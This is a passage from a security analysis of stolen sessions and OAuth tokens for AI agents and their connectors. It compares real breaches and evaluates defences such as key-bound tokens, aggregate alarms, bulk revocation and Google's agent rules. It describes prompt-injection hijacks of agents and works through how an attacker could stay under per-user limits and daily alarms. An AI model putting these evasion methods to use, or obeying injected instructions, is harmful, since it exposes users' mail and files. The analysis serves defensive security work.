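The login data included session cookies. A website gives the browser one after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). Anyone who copies the cookie to another computer may appear to be the signed-in user. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the login.

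The thieves used the accounts to run Claude at the owners' expense. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) describes free use of paid capacity as the likely motive, but adds that any data exposed in an account could help with fraud or further attacks. Someone signed in as the user could presumably also ask Claude to search any mail or files the user had connected. Anthropic's email does not report any such searches, but any that occurred would have stayed within the user's permissions.

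Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It gave no exact number of victims, according to InternetUA's *Через крадіжку сесій* (2026).

On 2 August 2026, dealers released a separate sample of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries free on the messaging service Telegram to attract paying customers. The identity company Okta examined the sample, which gives some idea of the supply.

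| Provider | Computers with its tokens | Different tokens | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 (71%) | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) |
| Microsoft | 1,753 (30%) | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) |
| Anthropic | 404 (7%) | 561 | 164 (29%) |

The sample does not come from the Claude campaign, and a free batch may be older or less valuable than what dealers sell. Some unexpired tokens may also have stopped working, for example because their owners signed out. Still, researchers at Okta, which sells products that detect stolen sessions, found tools that automatically pick out sessions for AI services, so finding a few hundred Claude accounts in such a collection takes little work.

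The table also suggests that attackers can bypass user scoping without using the agent. A thief with a working Google session can probably read the owner's mail directly. The agent's permissions matter only if the stolen session is for the agent's own service.

### Comparing the thefts

Some of the numbers below count people or organisations that a theft could have affected, and others count confirmed losses.

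| Case | What thieves took | Whose permissions | Number affected | Time to detection | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2014 | Profile data | Each app user's, including access to friends' profiles | Up to 87 million people | Over a year | Through app users' friends |
| Google Docs worm, 2017 | Contacts | Each user's | Under 0.1% of Gmail users | About an hour | Mail to victims' contacts |
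| Facebook, 2018 | Tokens, personal data | Each user's | 30 million people | 11 days after activity rose | From friend to friend |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens, Salesforce data, some mail | Mostly one account per organisation; each user's for mail | Over 700 organisations | 12 days after the first queries | One supplier's tokens |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Outgoing mail | Each installer's mail service key | About 300 organisations (estimate) | About a week | A software update |
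| Gainsight, 2025 | Tokens, Salesforce data | Each organisation's connection | Over 200 Salesforce systems | Unclear | One supplier's tokens |
| Klue, 2026 | Tokens, sales data | Each organisation's connection | More than a dozen confirmed; nearly 200 claimed | 1 day | One supplier's tokens |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Tokens, then customers' secrets | Each user's, then one employee's | Hundreds of Context.ai users; Vercel customers unknown | About two months | One supplier's tokens, then an employee's accounts |
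| Claude sessions, 2026 | Login cookies | Each user's | Unknown | Unknown | Malware on users' computers |

The Facebook, Context.ai and Claude cases are the best evidence about user scoping, because the thieves collected credentials that each opened one person's account. The Google Docs worm also used individual grants, but it ended before anyone had taken much. In these cases, limiting each grant to one person's account did not stop the thieves from collecting many.

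The largest recent thefts, from Drift, Gainsight and Klue, mainly involved connections that each served a whole organisation. They show that thieves can collect hundreds of grants that are each limited to one company. These connections probably had no limits between colleagues, so the thefts are not evidence that such limits fail.

User scoping would not necessarily have prevented those losses. If Klue had held a separate token for each salesperson instead of one for each company, the intruder's code would have collected those tokens too. Together, they would have opened every record that at least one connected salesperson could read, but no others. Individual tokens would have helped more if the thieves had obtained only a few of them, or if most employees had never connected an account, as with Drift Email.

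The theft of a whole store of tokens resembles the all-or-nothing case for hijacks. A thief who gets one token almost certainly gets the others, so user scoping gives little advantage over a shared account. The Claude thefts were different because each computer had to be infected separately, but the same few malware families infected large numbers of computers, and the stolen data ended up in the same collections.

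None of the thefts from token stores relied on a model following hidden instructions, the risk that AI companies measure and have sharply reduced. If an attacker sends 1,000 employees a message with hidden instructions every week for a year, and each message has an independent 0.01% chance of making the recipient's mailbox leak, the company can expect to lose about five mailboxes. If a supplier stores tokens for all 1,000 mailboxes, and thieves have a 1% chance of copying and using them in that year, the expected loss is ten mailboxes. Both probabilities are invented, but whatever their values, a model that better resists hidden instructions would reduce only the first loss.

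## Controls that act across all users and tokens

User scoping and task scoping both work within a single session. An attacker who hijacks a thousand sessions, or copies a supplier's whole token store, gets the access that every one of those sessions or tokens allows. To reduce the total harm, companies and their suppliers can make copied tokens harder to use, count activity across users, and cancel tokens in bulk once someone notices a theft. The evidence on these controls comes mostly from incidents and product documentation, with few controlled tests.

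### Short lifetimes and refresh rotation

An access token that expires within an hour limits how long a thief can use it, but an hour can be long enough to steal files from many people. Suppose a thief copies working access tokens for 1,000 people and wants five files from each. One search and five downloads per person add up to 6,000 requests, or fewer than two a second over an hour. Short lifetimes mainly protect people who have not used the agent recently, because their access tokens have already expired.

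Keeping refresh tokens in the same store removes much of that protection, since a thief may be able to use them too. Google warns developers who link agents to its office software that, without refresh tokens, users have to sign in again about every hour.

Refresh token rotation makes a copied refresh token riskier for a thief to use. Each time the connector uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief uses a copy first, the connector later presents a token that no longer works. The server cannot distinguish the thief from the connector, so it cancels every token issued from the same sign-in, and the user has to sign in again.

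Rotation detects a stolen token only if both the thief and the connector use it. If someone tried an assistant once and forgot about it, a thief could keep renewing that person's access for months without being detected. An intruder inside the connector's servers can also copy each new token as it arrives. Rotation causes some false alarms, because a connector that misses the server's reply during a network fault may retry with the cancelled token.

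### Binding a token to a key

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. Two OAuth standards change this by putting a fingerprint of a cryptographic key in the token and making the caller prove possession of that key. Under RFC 8705, the caller does this while setting up the encrypted connection. Under RFC 9449, usually called DPoP, the caller signs a short statement for every request, which a thief who copied only the token cannot do. The statement includes the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier.

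If a supplier stores its tokens alongside the key they are bound to, a thief can copy both. The supplier can instead keep the key in a hardware module that signs statements but never releases the key. Thieves then have to send their requests through the supplier's machines, and can no longer use the tokens once the supplier shuts them out. Until then, key binding gives no protection against an intruder who runs code inside the supplier's system, because the intruder can request signatures from the module just as the legitimate software does.

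One of the few controlled tests in this area found the same limit. *Delegation Without Trust* tested a broker, a program that issues narrow, key-bound tokens to agents and checks each of their calls. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to. VotalAI, whose staff wrote the paper, sells a product based on the same principles.

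Key binding also has no effect on a hijacked agent, because the agent's connector holds the right key.

### Tokens that identify the agent, the transaction or the recipient

RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, allows a token to identify both the user and the agent. The agent presents the user's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which returns a new token with the user as its subject and the agent as the current actor. A mail service that receives this token can log both, and it can count or block everything one agent does without locking out the employees. The standard also permits tokens that omit the agent, so companies have to require tokens that include it. A hijacked agent still gets a token that correctly identifies it and the user, so the benefit against harvesting is that services can count activity by agent.

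RFC 9396 lets an application request permission for a specific transaction instead of a general scope. A payment request, for example, can include the amount and the payee, and the resulting token covers only that payment. A thief who stole many such tokens would get little from each. The method suits payments better than open-ended work, because a request like "Deal with my inbox" doesn't list transactions to approve, and an agent that works overnight has nobody to approve them. More detailed grants might still have reduced the losses from Drift, the chatbot whose stolen tokens gave access to hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. If Drift needed only to record sales leads, a grant limited to lead records would have kept the thieves out of the support cases.

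The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough. A connector may accept only tokens meant for itself, and it must not forward them to another service. If a connector forwarded one to the mail service, the mail service could not reliably tell which connector was calling, so limits and logs for each connector would fail. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, the protocol prevents tokens from being reused on other servers by requiring each token to identify its intended server. But the connector then needs a second token for the mail service, which it keeps in its token store. Anyone who steals the tokens in that store gets ones that the mail service is supposed to accept.

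### Five files from each of 1,000 users

None of these token standards limits how much data leaves through valid requests. Many companies would add a limit per user, such as 50 files a day. An attacker who takes 5 files from each of 1,000 users in a day gets 5,000 files, with each user at only a tenth of the limit.

The theft raises the number of files opened across the whole application, but how clearly it shows depends on ordinary use. Suppose the assistant opens an average of 20,000 files a day for its 1,000 users, and the daily total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000. The theft raises the expected total to 25,000 if it happens in one day, or to 20,500 a day if the attacker spreads it over ten days.

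| Alarm level (files per day) | False alarms per year | Alarm during a one-day theft | Alarm during a ten-day theft | Alarm in ten days with no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 58 | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| 24,000 | 8 | 69% | 34% | 21% |
| 26,000 | One every two years | 31% | 3% | 1% |

At the middle alarm level, security staff would investigate eight busy days a year on which no theft occurred, and still miss almost a third of one-day thefts. The alarm would go off hardly more often during a patient attacker's ten-day theft than it would from ordinary variation. At the lowest level, it usually goes off during the ten-day theft, but it also usually goes off in a fortnight with no theft. Staff who see 58 false alarms a year may stop looking closely.

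The more users an assistant has, the harder it is to detect theft from a simple daily total. If the assistant had 100,000 users and its daily total varied by the same 10%, the standard deviation would be 200,000 files, and 5,000 stolen files would make no visible difference.

Unlike an alarm, a hard limit caps the loss no matter how many assistants an attacker hijacks. After ordinary use, a limit of 26,000 files a day leaves about 6,000 for the attacker to take on an average day, but 24,000 on a Sunday when employees open only 2,000. Reaching the limit also cuts off every honest user until the next day, so an attacker could trigger it on purpose to disrupt the company.

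### Counting users at each destination

If an attacker sends the stolen files to a single outside address, that address suddenly receives data from hundreds of employees' agents, which is more unusual than a busy day. A company could set an alarm for any unfamiliar destination that receives data from the agents of more than 20 employees in a day. If the attacker works through the 1,000 users evenly over eight hours, the alarm goes off after about ten minutes, when the attacker has taken 105 files from 21 people. Automatic blocking would save the other 4,895 files. If a person has to investigate first and takes an hour, the attacker gets about 625 more.

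This alarm counts people, so an attacker can't avoid it by taking fewer files from each one. It also works as well in a large company as in a small one. But legitimate events can trigger it too, since a new supplier, a staff survey or conference registration may lead many employees' agents to contact the same new address on the same morning. If that happens 30 times a year and a real campaign happens once, about one alarm in 31 is real. Automatic blocking would interrupt the 30 legitimate events, though a short delay while somebody checks may be acceptable.

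An attacker can avoid the count by giving each victim a different address. Grouping addresses by domain makes that harder, but not if the data goes to a file-sharing or web-form service that employees use every day. EchoLeak, for example, sent data through Microsoft Teams. For ShadowLeak, only OpenAI could easily have made such a count, because its servers sent the requests.

The postmark-mcp theft would have been easier to detect with this kind of count. Each affected organisation saw only its own messages, but the delivery service handled all of them and could have noticed that hundreds of unrelated customers were copying mail to the same recipient.

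### Cancelling tokens in bulk

After a theft from a token store, defenders may not know which tokens were copied, but they can cancel all of them without finding out. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens two days after the latest queries that Google's investigators had dated, so the cancellation prevented further use of the tokens but probably not much of the theft. If the thieves had worked through 700 organisations at a steady pace from 8 to 18 August, cancelling the tokens at the end of the second day would have spared about 570 of those organisations.

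The cancellation also did not cover Drift's tokens for other services. Both then and when Salesforce cancelled the tokens of Gainsight's apps, customers who had nothing stolen were disconnected too. This disruption gives suppliers a reason to wait for better evidence before cancelling tokens, but the delay gives thieves more time to use them.

Cancellation can also take effect slowly. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they may keep accepting a cancelled access token until it expires. *Delegation Without Trust* compares nine standards and token designs, and none fully provides prompt cancellation at every point that checks tokens. Cancelling a token also doesn't retrieve copied data or disable the passwords in it. Cloudflare still had to replace the access tokens it found in its stolen data.

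### Monitoring each application

Sign-in alarms missed much of this activity, so Microsoft now offers monitoring that links activity in Salesforce to the app responsible and shows which scopes that app holds. It can raise an alert when a connected app uses an IP address, a type of record or a part of the API that it hasn't used before. Companies need Salesforce's paid event monitoring to get the upgraded version.

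The product also lists apps with powerful permissions and apps unused for a long time, such as 90 days, so that administrators can remove them. This helps with the forgotten grants that refresh rotation protects poorly. Each app gets a risk score from 0 to 100, and a company can set the score that triggers an alert.

How administrators group the records affects whether they notice harvesting. One of Microsoft's sample queries counts requests by app, but separately for each user, internet address and program. Five requests from each of 1,000 users would therefore appear as at least 1,000 small rows. An administrator could remove the user from the grouping to get a total for the app, but such totals bring false alarms.

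Microsoft has published no false-alarm rates for these detections, but it removed two internet addresses from its public list of signs of the thefts after finding that they belonged to a researcher studying attacks. A company that had blocked everything on the original list would also have blocked that researcher.

A customer's monitoring normally covers only that customer. Salesforce, which could compare activity across its customers, warned Klue. The number of agents makes such comparisons more important. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents.

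### Google's rules for AI assistants

On 24 November 2026, Google announced new controls on how agents reach Gmail, Drive and its other office applications (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). It made a set of Google-run connectors generally available, with user confirmations, audit logs and controls for administrators. Thota and Calder's companion post, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (2026), presents them together with a gateway for agents in Google's cloud.

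The new terms go further by requiring any tool that an AI agent drives to use Google's connectors from 1 February 2027, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026). An agent's direct calls to the older interfaces will still work, but they will get the lowest quota and breach the terms. Programs without AI may keep using the older interfaces as before.

The agents remain user-scoped, since they inherit the user's permissions. The public Gmail connector can search mail, read it and write drafts, but cannot send, reply or forward, and this is the change that would most affect a hijacked session. An agent with no other tools could read the poisoned invoice message from the first section but could not forward the password resets. Agents often have other tools, though. Google's own Chat connector can send messages, and a web browser would let the agent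 send data to many more destinations.

Google gives selected partners the sending tools, and Smith points out that Anthropic's connector for Claude offers sending and forwarding. If other large AI companies get the same access, the restriction will apply mainly to products with relatively few users. An attacker who wants one text to work against as many users as possible would target the large assistants anyway.

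Quotas could in principle limit how much an attacker takes across all of an application's users. When Google introduced its usage tiers in May 2026, it said they protect against risks including "unintended large-scale data egress". On the standard tier, Google caps a project, roughly one developer's application, at 5,000 connector requests a day. Stealing five files from each of 1,000 people takes 6,000 requests, or six per person, so an attacker using an otherwise idle application would reach the cap after 833 people and could finish the next day. A legitimate assistant with 1,000 users would exceed the same cap if each made just over five requests a day. Its developer would then move to the higher tier, which would also let an attacker make more requests each day.

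Quotas at that level serve mainly to manage load. Google's *Usage limits* gives a threshold for Calendar of a million requests per project per day, above which charges may apply. Those charges will not deter a thief either, because the developer would be billed and the amount would be small. At the 10 to 50 cents per thousand requests that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives for the connectors, 6,000 requests would cost between 60 cents and $3.

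Other parts of the rules depend on honest developers, who must tick a box declaring that their software is an AI-powered agent. The connectors reject ordinary user-authorised apps without this declaration, but a malicious developer can leave the box unticked and have the app use the older interfaces as a conventional program. The connectors also ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, but they send the request to whichever program made the call, so a thief using a stolen token would presumably receive it and could confirm the action.

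Administrators can also use domain-wide delegation to authorise a service account to act as any employee. Google cannot apply the agent box to these accounts, so their access depends on the administrator's settings. Because one credential can open every employee's mailbox, the service account is in practice a shared account, even though each request is made in one employee's name.

The terms also govern copies of users' data. Developers must delete the data when a user disconnects, and Google may bar them from keeping search indexes and user profiles built from it for more than 30 days. Regular deletion would leave less for a thief to steal from a supplier whose users have left. It protects active users less, because an assistant that rebuilds its index every month still has an index of old mail that a thief could copy.

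Developers and business customers objected within days. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints that the rules could make it harder to build agents that use business data. *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail* (Fraga, 2026) describes criticism over costs, restrictions and security. Parekh calls the arrangement a "toll gate" and expects it to start a negotiation over who gets paid.

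Smith's comparison partly supports the objection about competition. With the same consent from the same user, a partner's agent can send an email, but an independent developer's agent can only draft it. Google might justify the difference by examining partners more strictly, but it has not said who qualifies. The drafting limit also makes agents less practical, since they cannot revise a draft after the user comments on it and have to create another. The rule has not yet taken effect, so whether it reduces theft is unknown.

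### The controls against the recorded thefts

The table applies three of the controls to the thefts in the previous section. The entries about what could have happened are judgements based on public accounts, which leave out many technical details.

| Theft | Key-bound tokens | Counts across users or customers | Bulk revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2014 | No effect: the quiz used its own access | A cap on profiles per app could have stopped most of it | Too late for data already copied |
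| Google Docs worm, 2017 | No effect: the attacker ran the app | Could have revealed it within minutes | Could stop the spread |
| Facebook, 2018 | No effect: Facebook's own flaw produced the tokens | Unusual activity revealed it, after a delay | Could stop further use |
| Fake Salesforce app, 2025 | No effect: the attackers ran the app | Little effect: one employee could be enough | Could stop further exports |
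| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Would have slowed it | Could have revealed it to Salesforce | Ended Salesforce access after 12 days |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | No effect: the connector did the copying | Could have revealed it to the mail service | No effect while the connector stayed installed |
| Gainsight, 2025 | Might have slowed it | Could have revealed it to Salesforce | Ended Salesforce access |
| Klue, 2026 | Little effect while the intruder's code ran | Salesforce noticed within a day | Replacing credentials limited further use |
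| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Might have stopped it | No effect on the choice of one employee | Might have stopped it in March |
| Claude sessions, 2026 | Would stop most use of copied cookies | Could reveal one thief using many accounts | Ended the takeovers Anthropic found |

Key binding has no effect when the user has granted access to the attacker. People who approved the fake Google Docs app gave its operator a token, and the operator would also have had the matching key. Key binding would have helped more at Drift, where the thieves took tokens to use elsewhere. If the keys had been in protected hardware, the thieves would have had to keep working through Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them. At Klue, the intruder's code was already running in the service that made the legitimate requests, so it could have exported the data from there without copying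 any tokens.

Bulk revocation could have mattered most at Context.ai. Cancelling every token when the company found the intrusion in March 2026 would have closed the attacker's route to Vercel's customers, if the attacker had not yet taken over the Vercel employee's account. Counting across users would not have helped, because the attacker needed only one well-placed person.

Replacing a credential can even be useless. Companies that used postmark-mcp had to remove the connector before replacing their mail service keys, because otherwise they would have given the new keys to the same connector.

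### Gaps that the reviews identify

*Delegation Without Trust* lists eight requirements for systems in which agents pass work to one another, including traceable authority, permissions that can only narrow, key-bound tokens and checks outside the model. None of the nine mechanisms it compares meets all eight. The two key-binding standards meet one each. Token exchange fully meets two: recording who delegated to whom and keeping lifetimes short. The grades are based on reading specifications and depend partly on interpretation. The paper's two tables grade the Model Context Protocol differently on key rotation, revocation and audit logs.

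In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the broker in the same paper cut the number of actions one compromised agent could reach from 8,100 to an average of 1.5. According to the paper, this average does not increase with the size of the system. But the total rises with each additional compromised agent, so 1,000 of them could together reach up to about 1,500 actions. None of the eight requirements limits that total.

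Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources from 2023 to 2026 and propose seven requirements, including a bound on aggregation. They identify this bound and enforcement while an agent is running as the main unresolved gaps. They separate the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where information came from and where it can go. They place aggregation in the second record, but user scoping relies only on the first.

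Their review also takes the single tool call as its basic unit and argues for a decision at each one. To limit aggregation, the system must also keep a running count that all those decisions can use, because whether the 5,001st file is one too many depends on the 5,000 before it, which may have left through other people's sessions. Several companies may each hold part of that count.

Researchers could test such counts with the simulated company of 1,000 employees proposed earlier. They would add a harvesting campaign to several months of ordinary requests, then measure how many files the attacker had taken by the time each alarm went off and how often it went off in months without an attack.
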